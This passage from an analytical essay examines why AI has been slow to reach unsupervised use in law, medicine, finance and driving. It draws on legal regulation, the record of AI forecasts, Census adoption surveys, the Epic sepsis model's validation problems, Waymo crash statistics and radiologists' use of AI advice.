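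LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents online, has been fighting such cases since at least 2011. It compensated customers in Missouri and changed its business there, then accepted conditions in North Carolina in 2015. Customers and competitors sued it again in California and New Jersey. The laws raised the company's costs and restricted its products but did not close it down. A small start-up or a charity might not have been able to afford the same litigation.

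Some places have changed the rules. In England and Wales, the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, for authorised people. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses solicitors and their firms there, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It does not suggest case law, because it might invent cases. It needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work.

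Most states let only lawyers own law firms, which makes it hard for technology companies to raise money and offer legal services on a large scale. Arizona dropped that restriction, and Utah let firms apply for exemptions from the ownership rules and the ban on unauthorised practice. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona and fell from 39 to 11 in Utah, where the state supreme court had tightened entry requirements. Utah's regulator had received only twenty complaints in total. Not all of these businesses use AI, so the numbers measure how open each market is rather than how much legal work AI does.

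### Three bottlenecks

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the most developed case against expecting cheap legal help from AI in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes that clients want, such as a settled dispute. They argue that AI can make outputs much cheaper, but that three bottlenecks will keep outcomes expensive unless the legal system changes.

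Regulation is the first consideration, because better models won't reach the people who need them if the law on unauthorised practice keeps AI tools from the public and ownership rules discourage new kinds of firm.

The second bottleneck is that opponents respond to each other. A lawsuit depends on whose case is stronger, so if AI lets both sides write twice as many motions, neither gains and both have more to answer. Curl and colleagues point to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them, and lawyers could wear down an opponent by demanding or delivering huge quantities. Average litigation costs at the largest American companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. Contracts have also grown longer, with merger agreements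 going from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

These figures fit the argument but don't prove it. Companies may have faced bigger disputes in 2008 for reasons unrelated to technology, and longer contracts may protect clients from real risks. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence on discovery is too limited to show what digitisation caused.

The third bottleneck is human involvement, which would remain even if legal drafting were free. Judges need time to decide cases, and clients need time to understand what they are signing. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Arbel also calculates that moving all US funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could use AI to decide cases faster, and one early report suggests that Brazil's courts are doing so. But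 Curl and colleagues want humans to keep deciding cases, which they acknowledge is a value judgment.

All of this could be true even if AI is good at legal work. The second bottleneck arises only if it is, because otherwise neither side could produce more. That bottleneck is one reason lawyers' jobs might survive very capable AI, much as demand for scans has helped protect radiologists' jobs.

The arms-race argument is weaker where the two sides start out unequal. Debt collectors already file claims cheaply and in bulk, while most defendants file nothing. If AI helps a defendant send a valid reply, the collector has to prove the debt or drop the case, and a more elaborate claim won't help if the debt isn't owed. In these cases, regulation is the main obstacle and the arms race matters much less.

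### A simple will

A simple will avoids most of the bottlenecks. For example, a married couple with one house and two adult children might want to leave everything to each other and then to the children in equal shares. Nobody is negotiating against them, and Curl and colleagues exempt estate planning from the adversarial bottleneck. The couple can read two or three pages in a few minutes, so human attention isn't much of a limit either.

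Regulation depends on where the couple lives. In England and Wales, writing wills is not a reserved activity, so a company can sell the service without employing a solicitor. In the United States, fillable forms have already made basic wills cheap, but a tool that advised the couple on which clauses to choose might count as practising law. AI will probably lower the price of this kind of work, and lawyers who depend on it are more at risk than those who handle lawsuits.

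A cheaper will may still be flawed. Curl and colleagues note that clients struggle to judge the quality of legal work even after it is done. Most mistakes in a will come to light only after the client has died. A missing witness signature can make the document invalid. If the couple had children from earlier marriages or owned a business, relatives might also contest the will in court, which would bring back the adversarial bottleneck.

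### Asking a chatbot

People with a legal problem can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini without waiting for a regulator or a law firm. The rules on unauthorised practice apply to whoever provides legal advice, not to the person asking for it. It is unsettled whether they apply to a chatbot's developer. The New York bar has warned that chatbots "hover on the line" of unauthorised practice. Some researchers reply that software isn't a person exercising legal judgement, or that it only provides information, as a printed guide does.

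It is hard to know how many people ask AI legal questions, because their conversations don't go through a court or law firm. Anyone who acts on the answer without consulting a lawyer is using AI unsupervised, so unsupervised use has reached the public without the authorisation that a firm like Garfield needed. Bibas wrote in 2025 that AI was probably already better than people who represent themselves. That is a lower standard than the one Drozdov and colleagues applied, but it is more relevant to someone who can't afford a lawyer.

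A chatbot also lacks some of the protections that come with a licensed lawyer. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that confidentiality did not cover 31 documents that a defendant had created with an AI tool and later given to his lawyers. Conversations with his lawyers about the same matters would normally have been confidential.

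## Are the famous misses representative?

The forecasts by Hinton, Musk and the carmakers are famous because they were wrong, so they can't show how often forecasts about AI fail. A fairer sample comes from the Census Bureau, which has asked American businesses since 2023 whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. At first they overestimated their use, then underestimated it, and recently they have been about right. But they were forecasting only whether they would use AI, whereas most of the famous misses were about AI working without people.

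### How a list of failures gets made

Writers who want to warn against hype look for forecasts that failed. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), an essay about AI and jobs, calls Hinton's advice on radiologists "a typical blunder". One example can't show that a blunder is typical, and a writer who wanted to defend AI forecasts could have chosen Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

Many of the best-known forecasters also had a commercial reason to predict early dates. Nissan, BMW, Ford and nuTonomy were all describing their own future products, and a start-up that told investors its taxis were fifteen years away would have struggled to raise money. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes two related biases towards early dates. Optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

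Nobody knows how many forecasts were never collected. By Brooks's count, all eighteen of the executives' promises that had come due by January 2026 had failed. Those eighteen would be 90% of the total if executives made only twenty dated promises in those years, but less than 4% if they made 500. The missing total matters less for driverless taxis, because Waymo's service near Phoenix was the only public one at the end of 2020. Any other company that had promised one by then was wrong, even if nobody recorded the promise.

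People seldom collect the opposite mistake, wrongly predicting that something won't happen soon. These predictions often have no date, so they have no clear point of failure. Brooks is unusual among sceptics in giving dates, so people can check his 2032 forecast for driverless taxis, which looks about eight years too late.

A more recent example is the investment firm Apollo's September 2025 chart, "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed AI use among companies with at least 250 employees slipping from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found that use in these companies had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40% in October. The Census Bureau had broadened its survey question after the 12% figure, so that figure can't be compared with the 40%, but the two 2026 figures can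 be compared with each other. Apollo was describing past use rather than making a forecast, but anyone who expected the decline to continue would have been wrong.

### Earlier studies of AI predictions

Searching for every published prediction can avoid singling out the failures. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

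In 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), the forecaster expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. These were spread over much the same range of years as the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts shared the old errors. They found little support for a popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters they could check gave a date within five years of their expected death.

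The fifteen failures are weak evidence of forecasters' skill. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the forecasts that had failed by then were exactly those that named an earlier year. The database also contains only published predictions, so it can't be used to correct for the bias towards optimists.

The study's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and both researchers accepted the explanation. The column they took to mean "expert" recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, so some people, including Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

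Armstrong then repeated the comparison using correct labels. Among people working on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but one would expect this pattern if optimists are more likely to choose the field.

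Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later examined five predictions in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), including two by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both critics of AI. The paper concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. But these five predictions were also chosen for their fame, so they can illustrate errors but not show how common they are.

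The most useful part of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study doesn't depend on the spreadsheet and draws on research showing that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and badly otherwise. Someone who forecasts human-level AI in twenty years doesn't get that quick feedback, but a business that forecasts its own use of AI finds out within months whether it was right.

### Businesses forecasting their own use

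The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million American businesses, asking each to respond every twelve weeks for a year. Since September 2023 it has asked whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. The bureau records the answers before anyone knows which will prove right, so nobody can select the failures afterwards. But only about one in ten businesses responds, and those that do may differ from the rest.

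*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares businesses' expected AI use with actual use six months later, using data from 2023 to 2026. At first, AI use grew more slowly than businesses expected, then faster for a short period, and most recently at close to the expected rate. The bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the forecasts were, on average, within two percentage points of actual use.

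An error of two percentage points was large at first, because so few businesses used AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) implies that they expected an even larger rise, from 3.8% to 6.5%. It isn't clear why the two figures differ, but actual use fell short of both. Growth rates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that only about 5.7% of businesses were using AI in September 2024, months after the share was expected to reach 6.5%.

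Later forecasts were much better. At the start of 2025 about 9% of businesses planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share did. In the last quarter of 2025 just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. The Economic Innovation Group also found in the same survey that businesses' expectations tracked later use well.

Forecast accuracy varied greatly between industries. In late 2025, finance and professional services, two sectors with many licensed workers, expected less growth than they later reported. Hinton and the carmakers, by contrast, predicted more than happened.

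The sequence looks like learning from feedback, but Highfill and Samuels say more years of data are needed to confirm that. The Census Bureau draws a new sample every year, so most of the accurate forecasts in 2025 came from different businesses than the poor ones in 2023. Individual errors can also cancel out in the national totals, as when one accountant plans to use AI but doesn't and another uses it without having planned to.

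These forecasts were also much easier than Hinton's. Each business looked only six months ahead, at something largely under its own control, and had to predict whether it would use AI but not how much.

Evidence that AI replaces labour is harder to find than evidence that businesses use it. Highfill and Samuels also compared businesses' reasons for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where more businesses wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount compared with other industries. The researchers had only industry-level data, so they could have missed changes within firms.

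*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither forecast can be checked until 2029, and both are tiny compared with the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei warned about.

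### Are regulated sectors slower?

Businesses in finance, health care and professional services use AI more than shops and restaurants do, according to Census Bureau figures. This suggests that regulation does not slow every use of AI.

| Sector | Businesses using AI, end of 2025 | Most recent figure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 43.7% (summer) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 37.6% (summer) |
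| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36.0% (summer) |
| Real estate | 24% | 29.0% (summer) |
| Health care and social assistance | 21% | 25.3% (to 1 November) |
| All businesses | 18% | 25.0% (to 1 November) |
| Retail | Not given | About 14% (to 3 May) |
| Wholesale | 13% | Not given |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | Not given |

Most 2025 figures come from Allen, and the summer 2026 figures come from CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*. The retail figure is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The health care figures are from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Census data. To comply with an executive order, the Census Bureau began asking in mid-October about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)",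 so the November figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

Health care's AI use is slightly above the national average, but the gap is shrinking. Averaged over twelve weeks of surveys, it fell from 2.9 percentage points at the start of the year to 1.8 points by early October. The sector also combines very different kinds of work, including child care. Nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

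The other sectors are just as mixed. Professional services includes lawyers and accountants but also advertising agencies and computer consultants, and the published data don't separate them. So these numbers can't show whether law firms use AI more than restaurants do, although the surveys of lawyers suggest they do.

The kind of work seems to matter more than whether it needs a licence. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that AI was used least in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. They add that liability may limit use where this work involves care or safety. Banks and law firms mostly handle text and numbers, which suit today's AI. Regulation may still be slowing their use of it, and this is hard to rule out because nobody can observe how much AI an unregulated bank would use.

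Bick and colleagues also tested four published measures of exposure, which resemble Goldman Sachs's estimate for legal work. Depending on the measure, exposure accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations. Office and administrative staff used AI less than their exposure would suggest. A high exposure score is therefore weak evidence that people in an occupation are using AI, and even weaker evidence that AI is replacing them.

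### From 18% to 78%

Estimates of AI use in the United States in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, largely because the surveys counted different things. The Census Bureau estimated that 18% of businesses used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from a survey of executives that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI in some form.

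These measures can differ widely even when all of them are accurate. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. If a third of the large firm's staff use it themselves, about 30% of all workers use AI.

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. Allen thinks differences in what surveys count and whom they ask are probably the main reason for the gap. Weighting by employment alone doesn't explain the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that when the Census Bureau's researchers weighted their 18% figure this way, it rose only to 32%.

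Wording probably explains part of the rest. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", the figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The Atlanta survey instead gives executives a list of technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

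None of these figures measures routine use. In the survey of workers, 41% used generative AI for their jobs but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### The back office and the regulated decision

A bank counts as an AI user if its marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot, even if AI plays no part in its lending decisions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that this kind of use is common. Among American businesses that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production is among the least common uses. For workers using generative AI, the most common task by far is writing or editing.

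These figures cover all industries, so they don't show how banks divide their use. But the Census Bureau used to ask whether businesses used AI in "producing goods or services", which for a bank ought to mean banking. Allen's growth rates imply that about 17% of finance businesses said yes in September 2025, compared with just under 10% of all businesses. Finance was therefore ahead in its main work too, so its high ranking isn't just a result of emails and marketing.

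AI can contribute to the main work without making the regulated decision, as when it summarises an application for a loan officer. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI told the Census Bureau that it only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number, and that just 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. But the Bureau didn't ask whether a person checks each output, so the survey can't measure unsupervised use directly.

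### Old methods in high-stakes decisions

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) has the broadest collection of cases where AI is used in the decisions themselves. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone acts on the prediction. One is COMPAS, which American courts use to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Others predict which children are at risk of abuse, which students will drop out and which borrowers will repay.

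Most of the 47 used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, which combines a few chosen factors into a score. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. "AI as Normal Technology," a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that shares authors with the catalogue, concludes that the use of AI in such areas lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

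The evidence is too narrow for such a broad conclusion. The catalogue dates from February 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, so it would have missed almost any use of language models. Its definition leaves out reading scans, driving and drafting contracts, since none of these predicts a person's future. The researchers were looking for systems to criticise, not drawing a random sample.

The old methods may also persist simply because they work about as well as newer ones. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that, for a range of tasks, a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. If a complex model predicts re-arrest no better than a short formula, a court has little reason to switch, and keeping the formula isn't a sign of delay.

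Some of the systems also make decisions with very little human involvement. Upstart, a lending company, claimed that its software fully automated more than 75% of loan decisions. The makers of Velogica, which assesses life insurance applicants, claimed that people reviewed fewer than 5% of applications. These are sales claims, but both industries are heavily regulated, and neither company seems to have waited for permission before automating most decisions.

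The record therefore supports a lag in unsupervised use of AI in regulated sectors, but not a general lag in its use. The choice of famous forecasts can't explain this lag away, because anyone can measure it from the date of a demonstration without using forecasts. Chest X-ray software took about five years to go from beating radiologists at detecting pneumonia to EU clearance for reading X-rays without a radiologist, and driverless taxis took five years to go from one passenger's solo ride to a public service.

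The choice of occupations could still exaggerate the lag. Radiology, driving and law attract attention partly because bold forecasts about them went wrong, while few predictions that software would approve loans made the news. A lending mistake usually costs the company money, and it can set interest rates to cover such losses. A missed cancer or a crash is much harder to price, so unsupervised AI may arrive later in medicine and driving than in lending, even under equally strict rules.

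## Why do systems that pass tests fall short in service?

Part of the delay between a demonstration and unsupervised use is technical. A system that passes a test can do worse in service because the test measured something other than the job, or because the patients or roads differ from those in the test. The worst failures may also be too rare to appear in testing, and people may use the system's advice poorly.

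### Scores that miss the job

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. The bar exam has limited validity as a test of AI's legal ability because it leaves out much of what lawyers do. A system can also be built around the wrong measure. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a healthcare algorithm that predicted how much patients would cost and used that prediction to measure how much care they needed. Cost is easy to record, but it depends partly on who can get care, and the algorithm enrolled too few Black patients.

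IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, went on sale long before anyone had shown that it helped patients. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. Most published tests measured concordance, or how often the program's recommendations matched doctors' recommendations. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93% agreement on 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore. In China, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer.

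Concordance is a poor measure of benefit. A program that always agreed with the doctors would score 100% without improving anyone's treatment, and one that correctly disagreed with them would score lower. In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that IBM had published no research showing how Watson affected patients. A year later they described internal IBM documents that contained criticism of its training on a small number of invented cases and examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Mondal and Bhardwaj classify Watson as a failure to carry over to new sites. That fits the Chinese results, but even perfect concordance at every site would not have shown whether Watson helped patients.

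### The Epic sepsis model

Data can also change between development and use. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes software that screens for diabetic eye damage. It caught 87% of cases in validation but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, where it also raised far more false alarms. Part of the difference arose because the clinics' cameras took poorer images than the cameras used in validation.

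The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model reads a patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic released it in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

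*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested a sepsis model already in wide use on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in most of those, doctors were already giving antibiotics promptly. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

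Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning hospitals do before deployment (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), but Michigan's alert threshold was within the range Epic recommended.

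The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, so the model appears to predict something the doctor already suspects. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured its effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) by discarding predictions made after certain points in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

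| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most to a hospital because a warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis. Before then, the model did no better than chance. Early predictions are also based on less data, so leakage doesn't explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell between the second and third rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that Epic's model relied more on what doctors had done.

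Performance also varied between hospitals and over time. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where patients were sicker and sepsis was more common (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). When COVID-19 arrived, the number of alerts jumped at 24 hospitals (Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. A model's alert threshold can therefore stop working while its AUC stays the same, because AUC measures only the ranking.

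### The rebuilt model

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis algorithm in February 2021 and released it in 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matched the international one (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients. Three evaluations published in 2026 found that it still raises many false alarms. Only one of them compared it with the original, and that one found the new version much better.

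*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and updated versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The updated version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated version at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing doctors the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did the same at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, but used the version that Epic supplies without local training.

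| Evaluation | Trained locally? | AUC per hospital stay | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The first AUC column uses one score from each hospital stay, usually the highest, to measure whether patients who developed sepsis scored higher than those who didn't. The second evaluates each prediction separately, which is closer to what a doctor faces when an alert appears.

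Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it counted only the eight hours before onset, which left out earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, so there was little time for false alarms. At Tufts there were about six false alerts for each true one when counted by stay, but 24 when counted by prediction. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the alert burden, lowered the AUC per prediction to 0.53 because an early false alarm could suppress a later true one.

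Leakage is now a smaller problem. When Wong and colleagues measured the model against the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, removing predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under the international definition of sepsis. Removing those made after the first order for a lactate test, another sign of suspicion, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The new model can therefore give some warning before doctors act, but according to Wong and colleagues, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. None of the three evaluations measured whether patients did better.

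### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A hospital sees enough sepsis to test a model within months, but fatal car crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without showing whether it is safer than people. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would need to drive. Suppose a self-driving car has the same chance of a death per mile, p, as human drivers. The probability that it covers n miles with no deaths is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). If that probability is only 5%, a record of no deaths is good evidence that the car is at least as safe as people. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, this requires about 3/p miles without a death.

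American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive n = 3/p, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2016 the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles.

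The test is also strict. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to have three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in twenty. After a single death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years earlier.

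Companies and researchers have since relied on more frequent events. Americans suffered about 77 road injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles without an injury. A large fleet should expect some injuries, but its injury rate can be compared with that of human drivers after a manageable distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It covered crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury, partly because these were common enough for statistical tests. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo (2026) to report significantly fewer airbag and injury crashes, although human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance.

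By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles. The company reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on the same roads (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). The 94% reduction amounts to 45 fewer crashes, or about three instead of 48. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). In that study, the reduction in all crashes varied more by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though differences in which crashes are reportable to the police may have affected the comparison.

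There is still little evidence on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would not have met the 95% standard. At its reported pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo probably passed 275 million miles around July 2026, ten years after the RAND report and almost six years after it opened to the public near Phoenix. Even that total combines miles driven by different versions of the software.

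Using injuries in place of deaths also raises the problem of construct validity again. A car could avoid most of the minor collisions that people have in cities and still handle a rare, dangerous situation badly, as Waymo's cars did in freeway work zones. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come only from mapped urban roads.

### When doctors get AI advice

Most AI in medicine advises a professional, unlike driverless taxis, which operate without anyone checking each decision. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether doctors given good AI advice do better than either the doctors or the AI alone. They had about 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

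In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though both judgements came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist would usually be better than giving it to both.

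Doctors can also trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%. A human check is therefore least reliable when the AI is wrong, which is when it is needed most. However, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

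The Swedish MASAI and German PRAIM studies found better results in everyday breast screening. PRAIM's alerts appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement, so they couldn't influence it. MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, which is close to the division of labour that Agarwal and colleagues recommended. These results are compatible with theirs if the benefit depends on when and how radiologists receive the AI's advice.

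A weak sepsis model can apparently help if someone is ready to act on its alerts. In a randomised study from August to December 2019, the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland added an alert from Epic's original model to some patients' usual care and notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics sooner, according to *Epic’s sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results* in Becker's Hospital Review, and MetroHealth says they spent more days alive and out of hospital. The study can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

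Staff may also ignore the alerts. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. In a study of TREWS at several hospitals, sepsis deaths fell among patients. The two systems also differed in their training data and in how they defined sepsis, so staff involvement may not be the main reason for the different results.

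### Tests of outdated models

Some disappointing results may not reflect what current AI can do, because the researchers tested old or cheap models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked for this problem in 18,574 papers evaluating language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

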